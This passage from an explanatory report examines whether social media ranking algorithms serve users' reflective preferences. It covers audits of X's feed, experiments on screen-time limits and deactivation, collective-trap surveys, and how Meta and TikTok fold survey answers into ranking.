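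The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.201. The researchers started with the language model GPT-4o, whose ratings had a lower correlation with people's, 0.165. They then trained it further on the 600 posts that had produced the most agreement in a set of 1,000, which raised the correlation to 0.294, about as good as averaging the ratings of eight people. Adjusting the predictions to each person's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.334. The 2026 study used this personalised version.

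These figures somewhat understate agreement, because two people who each see a single value in a post, but different ones, give the same rating to 17 of the 19 values and still have a slightly negative correlation. Even so, a model can agree with people better than they agree with one another and still be imprecise. Caring, dependability and universal concern, all of which X demoted, were among the four values on which individual raters differed most from the consensus. Random labelling errors would tend to hide a relationship between values and promotion, but consistent errors, such as misreading sarcasm as kindness, could create a false one.

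For eight of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. Personalised labels may reproduce this tendency, so some of the match between users and the accounts they follow could come from people reading their own values into posts. This tendency does not as easily explain a negative correlation for the posts that For You promoted.

### Why replies might mislead the algorithm

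Epstein told Stanford University (2026) that platforms assume "engagement equals values". His team's figures partly support this for likes and reposts, which tended to go to posts that matched users' values. The posts Democrats reposted matched their values better than posts from accounts they followed generally did. Replies were barely correlated with users' values, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative.

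Epstein and colleagues suggest that this causes a feedback loop. When a Democrat replies to a post that offends her, the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows her more similar posts, some of which she also answers. Even infrequent replies can have this effect because the algorithm has given them so much weight. The researchers cite Twitter's 2023 documentation as showing that a reply could count up to 27 times as much as a like, which is half the ratio that CSMaP's figures imply.

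The data on replies are thin. The researchers had labels for 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If the same share applies to the labelled acts, only about 65 were replies, split between the parties. No one changed the weight on replies to see whether the feed changed. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation needs a causal test with more data. In Fast Company Middle East, however, they call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun" and describe the amplified content as more than four times as misaligned for Democrats. That ratio means little because the second study found a slightly positive figure for Republicans.

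The data also allow an explanation that doesn't depend on the user's own replies. The posts that get the most likes, reposts and replies across X match Republicans' values better than Democrats'. If the algorithm favours posts that are popular across the platform, a Democrat who never replies could still get a feed that clashes with her values, and lowering the weight on her replies would do little to change it.

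Users may also think carefully before replying to an objectionable post. A nurse who corrects a false claim about vaccines replies because the post clashes with her values, and she may be glad afterwards that she did. Dan regretted his replies in the argument about the referee, but the study did not record regret. It shows that replies are a poor guide to whether users share a post's values, which makes them a doubtful sign that users want more posts like it.

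A feed that matches someone's values may not be the feed they would choose. A person might rank caring for others first and still prefer funny animal videos to appeals from charities. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users set how much each value should count, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from X's own. These choices are more direct evidence of what the participants wanted from a feed than a questionnaire about their values would be.

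### The 2023 audit of Twitter

An earlier audit, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), asked users directly which posts they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Americans in February 2023, when X was still called Twitter. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the same questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it.

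Participants could take part up to four times, and they completed 1,730 surveys in all. Immorlica and colleagues appear to have used this dataset when they looked for a link between anger and likes, so each entry is a completed survey rather than a separate user.

Readers judged that the tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations. Partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies were each 0.24 standard deviations higher. After reading the algorithm's tweets, readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms want users to return. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

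The 2023 preprint of the same title by Milli, Carroll and colleagues includes the raw answers, which can be easier to picture than standard deviations. Readers saw at least some anger in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose and 52% of those in the chronological timeline. After reading a political tweet, they felt worse about their opponents 38% of the time with the algorithm and 34% of the time without it. The algorithm made a noticeable difference, but people who follow political accounts would have seen plenty of anger in either timeline.

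The answers about which tweets people wanted depended on the subject.

| Do you want tweets like this? | Chronological timeline | Algorithmic timeline |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets to the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic timeline. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm served users' revealed preferences better than their stated ones, particularly in politics.

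In terms of the earlier illustration, ranking by engagement seems to have done worse than chance for political tweets and slightly better than chance for tweets overall. But a chronological timeline is not a random sample of what the algorithm could have chosen, because the algorithm also drew on accounts that users didn't follow. Only 57% of the tweets it chose came from accounts users followed, compared with 69% in the chronological timeline, where strangers' tweets can appear through retweets.

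A chronological timeline also favours accounts that post often. Reuters and the *New York Times* each appeared more than 500 times in participants' chronological timelines, and accounts advertising video game deals were common. An improvement of two percentage points over such a timeline is modest for a system that can choose from a vast number of tweets and use each user's history. But users already wanted most of the chronological tweets, so a three-point scale left little room for improvement.

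### One account that appeared 1,387 times

Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 151 times in participants' chronological timelines and 1,387 times in their algorithmic ones. The audit collected the top ten algorithmic tweets in each of 1,730 surveys, and Musk wrote roughly one in twelve of them. The next largest increase for any account was 144 appearances. During the study, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied. If the report was right, the audit partly measured the effect of an owner's instruction rather than of predicted engagement, and its results don't show how users would have rated the timeline without that instruction.

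The increase in unwanted political tweets may also come partly from the participants' politics. For left-leaning users, the algorithm raised the right-leaning share of political tweets from 8% to 16%, while right-leaning users saw about 21% from the left in either timeline. Three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so a change that mainly affected them could shift the average substantially. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. People who will install a browser extension for $10 may also use Twitter differently from those who won't.

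Stated preferences in this study were not especially reflective. Participants took about half an hour to answer ten questions about each ordinary tweet and up to fourteen about each political one, for roughly 18 tweets, which left ten seconds or less per answer. They also reported how angry each tweet made them, which may have made them less willing to say they wanted an angry tweet. "Tweets like" this one could mean tweets with the same author, subject or tone. A participant might want more news about abortion law but not another insult from the same account, and the algorithm couldn't infer which she meant from her single answer.

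### A timeline built from what users wanted

Milli and colleagues used the answers to simulate a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", then picked the ten highest-scoring tweets for each user, breaking ties at random. Compared with the algorithm's timeline, this one contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, less partisanship and less political hostility.

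Most of the political improvement came from showing users fewer tweets from their political opponents. Hostility towards users' own side fell, but hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. The timeline did not significantly change how users felt about either side. A user who enjoys seeing her opponents mocked may both click on such tweets and say she wants them. Answers like hers reduce the advantage of surveys over engagement metrics.

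Agan and colleagues had found the reverse on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference would have reduced the advantage of posts from a user's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not just in haste. This is plausible, since many people would defend ignoring a party they consider dangerous, but few would defend wanting to hear only from their own race. The more reflective choice is therefore not necessarily the more open-minded one.

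The simulation probably understates what a platform could do. Users wanted nearly two-thirds of their roughly 18 tweets, so the method often had to choose at random among tweets they had said yes to. It worked more like a filter for unwanted tweets than a ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer increased users' exposure to their own side. A platform could also search thousands of tweets for civil ones from the other side, which were scarce in these small pools because the algorithm had chosen half the tweets for engagement.

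### What has changed since the audits

The algorithm that Milli and colleagues studied is no longer in use. In April 2023, two months after they collected their data, Twitter's published code predicted ten kinds of engagement. The 2026 code predicts fifteen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer used AI to read a later update, lists the time a user spends on a post among the signals. If a long pause over an infuriating post counts in its favour, a user could cause the algorithm to show her more such posts without replying to any.

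The 2026 study isn't an audit of the current system either, because its data come from autumn 2024. It does show that Milli and colleagues' main concern still applied after Twitter became X. The two audits took place about twenty months apart, with different participants and measures. Both found that the algorithm chose posts that fitted users' stated wishes or values less well than posts in a chronological comparison, although in 2023 this was true only of political posts. Neither can show whether X still gives replies enough weight to sustain the proposed feedback loop.

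### One minute and ten coins

Audits of real feeds can't show what people would do with full control over the ranking. A study by Kim and colleagues, in which young participants designed feeds for an invented person, came closer. Before the interviews, each participant had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts from high- and low-quality sources and react "instinctively and naturally". Participants then looked at eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but their reactions showed no significant preference for those sources.

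The researchers counted a gap between stated and revealed preference when someone engaged with a low-quality kind of post after giving it no more than one coin. By this measure, 34 of the 38 eligible people had a gap, but the test is lenient and probably overstates how common real conflicts are. People had ten coins to spread over eight posts, so someone who liked all the posts about equally would have to give several of them a single coin. If one of those came from an unreliable source and she had reacted to a similar post, she would count as conflicted.

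The one-minute limit encouraged the hurried behaviour that the researchers wanted to compare with careful choice. Kim and colleagues based it on evidence that Facebook users view about three posts in 20 seconds. But users could like all eight posts, while they had a limited number of coins, so any coin they gave to gossip couldn't go to science news. Some of the difference may therefore come from scarcity rather than reflection.

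In the interviews, participants chose one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and built a feed from 15 posts. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement on Facebook. The participants' rankings resembled the engagement ranking even less than random orderings did. This suggests that participants actively avoided some popular posts, but it is little evidence of what a personalised algorithm would have chosen for the same people.

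The comparison favoured the participants' feeds in other ways. The engagement ranking was not tailored to the invented person's interests, and the participants who judged their own feeds more satisfying had just spent much of an hour making them. In a fairer test, someone other than the participant would have compared each participant's feed with a personalised one, without knowing which was which.

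Unlike the simulated Twitter timeline, the designed feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, though they leaned left and the engagement ranking leaned right. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But they had balanced the 15 posts politically beforehand, six of the 20 participants were independents, and people may be more willing to recommend opposing views to a stranger than to choose them for themselves.

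Some participants' experiences fit the account of replies on X. One had liked a conspiracy theory post and then received many similar posts they did not want. Another, who was among the most satisfied with their feed, explained, "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Both were describing algorithms that learn from behaviour. The satisfied participant may have had a better algorithm or better habits, or may have noticed less of what the algorithm was doing. There is some reason to suspect the last, since Epstein and colleagues' participants thought, on average, that X's feed suited their values better than it did.

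## Whether people spend more time than they would choose

The audits of X compared the posts people saw with the posts they wanted or valued. But someone could want every post on her screen and still wish she had stopped an hour earlier. Social media users worldwide average more than two hours a day on social platforms. That figure alone doesn't show a problem, because people also spend a lot of time on things they love.

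Economists separate a self-control problem from a strong liking by comparing what people do with what they would have chosen for themselves in advance. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) do this in three ways. They ask people to predict their own use and check the predictions. They offer people limits on their future use, which someone who simply likes Instagram has no reason to want. They also pay people to cut down for a few weeks and see whether use stays low after the payments stop. If it does, the apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them now makes people want them more later.

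Comparing users' predictions with their actual use identifies people who underestimate their use because they don't realize they will spend more time than they want. These people see no need for a limit, so offering limits instead identifies users who expect the problem and predict their use accurately.

A habit can be a rational choice. In economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, people know that consuming something now will increase their demand for it later, and take this into account. A rational addict who learns in April that the price will go up in May cuts down in April, because a weaker habit will make it easier to consume less in May. She wouldn't pay for a lock on her own phone, because she expects to follow her own plans.

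### A bonus and a limit

Allcott and colleagues tested these predictions between March and July 2020. They recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media, and analysed data from 1,933 people with Android phones. Each participant installed an app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. The researchers call all of this social media use, although people do many other things in a browser. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. Nearly all the rest said they used them too much, and would ideally have cut their use by 34% on average.

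The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They announced this bonus three weeks before it began.

| Period | Effect of the bonus on daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before it began | −5 minutes |
| Three weeks while it ran | −56 minutes (39%) |
| First three weeks afterwards | −19 minutes |
| Next three weeks | −12 minutes |

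The apps were therefore habit-forming, but people didn't behave like rational addicts. In the researchers' model, someone who fully allowed for the habit would have cut her use by about 16 minutes a day before the bonus started. Just before it started, participants were using the apps only about two minutes a day less. They made most of their small early reduction soon after the announcement, when planning ahead should have had the least effect. They knew about the habit, since they predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, but they did little to prepare for it.

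The limits give more direct evidence of a self-control problem. The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, starting the next day. On reaching a limit, some could extend it at once, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. Nobody was paid to set a limit, but 89% set one strict enough that it would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, and its members were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

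Participants with neither the bonus nor the tool underestimated their future use by six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers reminded them of their recent use and paid them for accuracy. They therefore expected most of their overuse, the kind of overrun that moreishness causes in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

People spent more than half of the 22 minutes on other apps on the same phone, where they had been less likely to set limits, so the tool reduced their total phone time by less than 11 minutes.

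### From 16% to 31%

The study's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, about twice the measured effect of the limits. The researchers get from that effect to the 31% in two steps. The bonus of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, so if demand is linear, each dollar per hour cuts it by about 22 minutes. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, as much as a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have, so the researchers take $1.09 as the strength of temptation. People act as if an hour on these apps were worth $1.09 more to them than they would have said in advance.

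The second step adds the habit. An extra minute of daily use in one three-week period directly adds about 0.34 minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and 0.49 over all later periods. Those added minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect of temptation is:

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of 153 minutes. About half of the estimate comes from the model, and one result fits the model badly. If habits fade as people cut down, the effect of the limits should have grown over time, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues point this out and suggest that people may have lost some motivation.

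Other choices make the 31% estimate cautious. It assumes that the tool removed all temptation, although many people could postpone their limits, and most of the alternative calculations give a higher figure. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the estimate. But the surveys guided participants step by step in setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that just offering the tool would have had less effect. The 16% figure is a safer measure of what people do when someone helps them set limits. The 31% figure is a reasonable guess at what they would do without any temptation, but it depends on how habits work over longer periods than anyone observed.

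Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The earlier working paper's estimate for the first group was 26%.

The estimated loss is small for each user, about 22 cents a day, because people overvalue even the most tempting minutes by no more than $1.09 an hour, and many of the extra minutes are nearly worth having. Across 254 million American users, the loss comes to roughly $20 billion a year. The brief cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of benefit a year, beyond anything they pay. People can therefore overuse a service and still be much better off with it than without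 it.

### Whether wanting a limit proves anything

People might set limits to please the researchers or because they chose carelessly. A 2021 study by Carrera and colleagues found that both can inflate demand for commitment devices, which are ways of restricting one's own future choices. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept setting limits for 12 weeks, whereas Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Their participants who used stricter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction. And when participants chose between the bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they wanted the bonus as an incentive to use their phones less, even if it might earn them less money.

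This is a good answer for the experiment, but it doesn't explain why so few people restrict their phone use outside it. Sugden wanted to judge self-control problems by how many people use tools to restrain themselves. By that standard, the experiment found a problem in 78% of people offered the tool, but only 5% of the people surveyed at the start had been using any app to limit their phone use. The rest may not have known about such apps, or may have found them too easy to override. Or the wasted time may not matter much to them, which would fit the modest $4.20 they were willing to give up.

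Stricter tools generally reduce screen time more, according to *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on self-control tools. That doesn't show which tool people would prefer on reflection, because a phone that never unlocked would reduce screen time most. *Can't Stop* (2026), a paper on endless scrolling through short videos, notes that time limits and lockouts work but often reduce users' agency. A short delay may be a compromise. Someone who has to wait two minutes to reopen Instagram is deciding about a moment slightly in the future, when the temptation may have passed. Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let users override a limit immediately.

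The limits people set could also help distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when choosing in advance. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time. Both lengthen sessions, but users should set tighter limits for the next day after an app introduces an addictive feature, and looser limits after it introduces an engaging one. A platform could look for this difference in an A/B test.

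The estimates date from 2020, early in the pandemic, and TikTok wasn't among the six apps. Short videos have since spread to most platforms. *Can't Stop* cites evidence that they are associated with longer screen time than text-based platforms and make it harder for people to stick to their intentions. Overuse may therefore have grown, but the 2026 brief still relies on the 2020 data. The study also excluded anyone under 18. A trial in Illinois schools, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Reducing Adolescent Social Media Use*, is paying students to cut down and testing commitment devices. It is due to run until August 2027.

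### Weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested how people get on without a platform altogether, rather than with limits on its use. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, they had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day. Participants reported spending less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations.

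After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and valued it less. Perhaps they had found that they missed it less than they expected. If so, the sums people demand before trying life without Facebook overstate what they would lose, and their later, better-informed choices are closer to what they would prefer on reflection. But a weaker habit would also have both effects, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from learning and how much from habit.

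*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that revises some of these findings. It studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers offered some people $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and paid the others $25 to stay off for one. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but unpaid academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

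Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations higher on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small; the average psychological intervention in a review the researchers cite improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

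Tracking data from participants' phones showed that most of the time freed by leaving Facebook, and all of the time freed by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The 2018 experiment had relied on people's own accounts of how they spent the time, which hadn't made this clear. The later experiment therefore mainly compared Instagram with other apps, so a small effect on mood is unsurprising and is little evidence of what an extra hour offline would do.

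The *Digital Addiction* experiment is more informative on that question, because people who received the bonus didn't noticeably switch to other apps. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, satisfaction with life, depression and anxiety didn't clearly change. These results are evidence against the claim that social media makes most adults miserable. They are weaker evidence against overuse, since someone might prefer to spend an hour practising the guitar even if it leaves her mood unchanged. Participants with the limit tool brought their phone use closer to their stated ideal, but their wellbeing didn't clearly improve.

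Both deactivation experiments took place before American elections, when feeds may have been unusually stressful. The larger one included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded those most attached to the platform, who might gain or lose the most. *Deactivation Experiment* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that most earlier research comes from the United States and Western Europe. After pilots with 894 people in three countries, the centre planned to collect data worldwide throughout 2026 on the effects of cutting down on social media for two weeks.

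### Leaving alone and leaving together

A person can have perfect self-control and still use a platform that she wishes didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked what students would accept, or pay, for all the participating students at their university to deactivate too. Students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the researchers might act on their answers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Product market traps in social media*.

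| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| User leaves, and the researchers ask others to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants leave, average for users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants leave, average including non-users | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user would need to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $24 to have everyone quit. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore about $79 worse for her than nobody having it. Most of the value she appears to get from the app is protection from being left out, a risk that the app's own popularity creates. Among people who kept using a platform they wanted to see deactivated, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Only 5% of respondents would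 have preferred a world without Maps, which was included as a comparison because it has no social side.

The $55 shows that a user would lose something by leaving on her own, as defenders of revealed preference would expect, but not that she benefits from the platform's existence. An economist who added up the large sums people demand to give up social media would therefore count the fear of missing out as a benefit.

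The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, so the average of $6 depends on a minority with strong feelings. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week shutdown, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app. A student might welcome a month's break before exams without wanting TikTok to disappear. Students may also have been willing to pay because they disapproved of how others spend their time. Deseret News (2026) reports that the *World Happiness Report* for 2026 repeated the finding that most of the students wished the platforms didn't exist. But this was the same kind of narrow sample, and older people who use Facebook to keep in touch with relatives might answer differently.

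The trap also differs from the self-control problem that limits reveal. A student might check Instagram each evening because her friends arrange their weekends there. She predicts her use correctly, doesn't want a limit and would make the same choice after an hour's thought, but she regrets the pattern that she and her friends have settled into. Even a ranking system with perfect information about her reflective preferences would show her their posts about weekend plans, because she wants to see them given what her friends are doing. She might be glad if the app stopped giving her friends reasons to post so often, but she can't express that through what she clicks.

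## Measuring what people prefer on reflection

Platforms have no obvious way to learn about wishes that users can't express by clicking. In a reply to Vendrov and Nixon's essay, an engineer on Netflix's recommender system raised the general problem of how to measure whether a recommender system is aligned with its users' interests. The engineer was certain that people would rather have Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations than random ones, and thought that in this basic sense both were already aligned. But without a measurement, nobody could tell whether a change had made them more aligned.

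Another commenter had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to unwanted viewing, and so doubted even the comparison with random recommendations. This person suggested a minimal test of whether users are better off because the system exists. The experiments in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram come close to that test, but they took weeks and gave one result for a whole platform, whereas a ranking system needs a number for each user and item.

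The engineer also saw problems with asking people. Only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, and most don't want to work on improving an app that takes up a tiny part of their day. If Netflix recommended what people said they wanted and more of them then unsubscribed, it would be unclear what that meant. The engineer also argued that because Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing, the company could diverge from what people want only if their own spending did too.

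Companies have nevertheless tried several measures. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop of 18 people, mostly from seven large platforms and three universities. Participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back more than chronological order does, but thought other signals could improve on it. Cunningham and colleagues consider surveys about individual items and better measures of quality the most promising. Some of their evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents and some from unnamed platforms, so outsiders can check only part of it.

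### What to ask and what to observe

The most direct method is to ask users about an item they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys, and several platforms have built models that predict the answers. Questions can distinguish between motives that lead to the same click. For example, someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress. The platform also chooses whom to ask, so a creator's fans can't flood the survey as they can flood a post with likes. But people asked immediately may still be caught up in the item. Someone halfway through an argument about a referee might say it was well worth his time, then think otherwise later.

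Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, proposes asking people which items seemed worthwhile a few days after they saw them. The ranking system would combine these ratings with what the user is drawn to, which items led her to others she valued, and when she would have preferred a walk or a nap. Occasional interviews would prompt more considered answers. Because the sources would check one another, the system would be less likely to maximise one flawed number. It could also learn which quick, plentiful signals predict the slower ratings, and use those signals to rank items.

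Delaying the rating would suit Chandra, whose distress about the famine might hide how much she valued the report. It would work less well for a forty-second video that she has forgotten by Thursday. Forethought accepts that people may struggle to judge what was useful to them. It also notes that a good system needs plenty of data on users' long-term preferences, which people may not supply until the system is good. The proposal still needs testing, and even if it works, it won't collect ratings for things people didn't see, such as the documentary Ben never watched.

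Negative feedback includes hiding a post, reporting it or pressing "see less". A model can predict these actions and subtract the predictions from the post's ranking score. Negative feedback adds information that likes don't capture. Meta found in 2022 that some people like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind. But negative feedback is rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis that put negative reactions at about 0.5% of the number of positive ones. Adding a prediction of dislike still raised the share of posts that people called worth their time by 3.3%. People also report opponents' posts to make them less visible to everyone, so some platforms limit how much such reports count.

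Quality labels give an item the same score for every user. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Platforms can also base a label on who engaged with an item. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that attracted people of different political views tended to be more helpful and respectful. These labels are useful against spam and scams, which hardly anyone would want on reflection. But they are a poor measure of one person's preferences. A label for informativeness would give Ana's goat video a low score no matter how glad she was to have seen it.

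Return visits show whether someone chose to come back, which takes more of a decision than letting the next video play. But it is hard to credit a visit to any one item. Platforms want to know which weights on likes, replies and other actions bring the most people back, and workshop participants reported no agreed way to find out. Testing weights takes large, long experiments, so a company can try only a few combinations. Past data can mislead, because people who reply tend to differ in other ways from people who don't. Participants did think bookmarks, long comments and other actions that take effort were better signs of future visits than quick actions.

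The Netflix engineer's argument about subscriptions relies on this measure, which is better than counting hours. But people also return out of habit or because they fear missing out. By this measure, the student who opens Instagram every evening to see her friends' plans would count as a complete success.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

A platform can ask users about only a tiny share of the items it shows, so it has to predict their opinions of the rest from those answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for short videos. Facebook asks a single question in randomly selected viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Facebook collects thousands of answers a day. Random selection matters because people who volunteer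 opinions may have unusually strong ones.

Engineers then reduce the five possible answers to two and train a small model to predict which one a user would give. Its inputs include predictions from Facebook's main ranking model, such as how likely the user is to share the video, along with other information about the user and the content. The small model can therefore learn which patterns of behaviour are associated with a good answer. For example, a long watch might be a stronger sign of a good answer when the user is also likely to follow the creator. Because the small model doesn't have to learn everything about videos from the answers, it can be trained on fewer of them.

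The next step is to correct for who responds. Suppose Facebook asks 10,000 people about cookery videos. Of the 2,000 heavy users, 10% reply, and 160 of those 200 say the video matches their interests. Of the 8,000 light users, only 1% reply, and 32 of those 80 say so. The raw figure is 192 out of 280, or 69%. To correct it, analysts weight each answer by one divided by the chance of getting it. A heavy user's answer then counts 10 times and a light user's 100 times:

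(160 × 10 + 32 × 100) / 10,000 = 48%

TikTok's researchers use the same method. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to predict who would submit a survey, and one of the most useful predictors was how many surveys the person had submitted before. Weighting helped most in the quarter of cases where a reply to the satisfaction survey was least likely. In those cases, the chance that the main model correctly picked out a disliked video from a pair rose from 71% to about 86%. This is encouraging, but the researchers could test it only on people who had answered.

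The platform then adds the prediction to the ranking score. In Yu and colleagues' version, the rule is:

score = Σ (survey weight × predicted chance of that answer) + scores for likes, follows and other actions

In the earlier example, the post about tax refunds scored 0.22 and the insult to the user's home town scored 0.47. If a model predicts a 60% chance of a good survey answer for the tax post and a 20% chance for the insult, a survey weight of 1 raises their scores to 0.82 and 0.67. Any weight above about 0.63 puts the tax post first, even if replies count as much as before.

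Finally, engineers compare the new ranking with the old one in an A/B test. In Meta's test, which had more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey results show that the method gave people more of what it was designed to find. They are weaker evidence about reflective preference, because Meta used survey answers both to train the model and to judge it, and because a video can match someone's interests and still keep her up too late. Asking a different question a few days later would be a harder test.

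### How accurate the Reels model is

Meta also compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing users' interests. When those rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised this figure, known as precision, to 63.2%. Recall, the share of matching videos that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

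Together, these figures imply that about 39% of the videos compared matched users' interests. For every 1,000 videos, the results would have been roughly as follows.

| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified as a match | 178 | 260 |
| Wrongly identified as a match | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Correctly identified as not a match | 416 | 456 |

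The earlier rules were right slightly less often than a system that always predicted a video would not match a person's interests, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The survey-trained model is clearly more accurate than that baseline, but it still misses a third of the videos that people say match their interests, and more than a third of the videos it predicts will match do not.

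Social Media Today reported that Facebook's alignment with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. But the first figure is the precision of the old rules, and the second is the accuracy of the new model. Precision rose by 15 percentage points, less than the 20-plus that the comparison suggests. Both figures measure how well a method predicts survey answers, not how much of the feed matches people's interests.

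### Few answers, from unusual people

Having few survey answers limits what surveys can do, even when a model predicts the missing ones. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. The same model could also predict well for some users or subjects and badly for others. For example, it might do better with cats than with politics.

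In the earlier illustration with value and appetite, a noisy survey was a better target than engagement, but the illustration assumed a survey answer for every item. Predictions that match the answers so loosely would lose most of the benefit. Platforms have to predict engagement too, but their engagement models are trained on billions of examples and may be much more accurate, so ranking by engagement could still work better. This is a good argument for using predicted answers alongside engagement instead of in place of it.

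Weighting answers corrects only for differences that the platform has recorded. In the cookery example, 40% of the light users who answered said the videos matched their interests. If those who ignored the question were bored by the videos, the true share among light users might be 30%, and the corrected figure of 48% should have been 40%. Heavier weights also mean that a few odd replies can change the result, since each light user who answered represents a hundred people. Some people may tap any answer to get rid of the question, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of TikTok's survey.

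### Flattering answers and the choice of question

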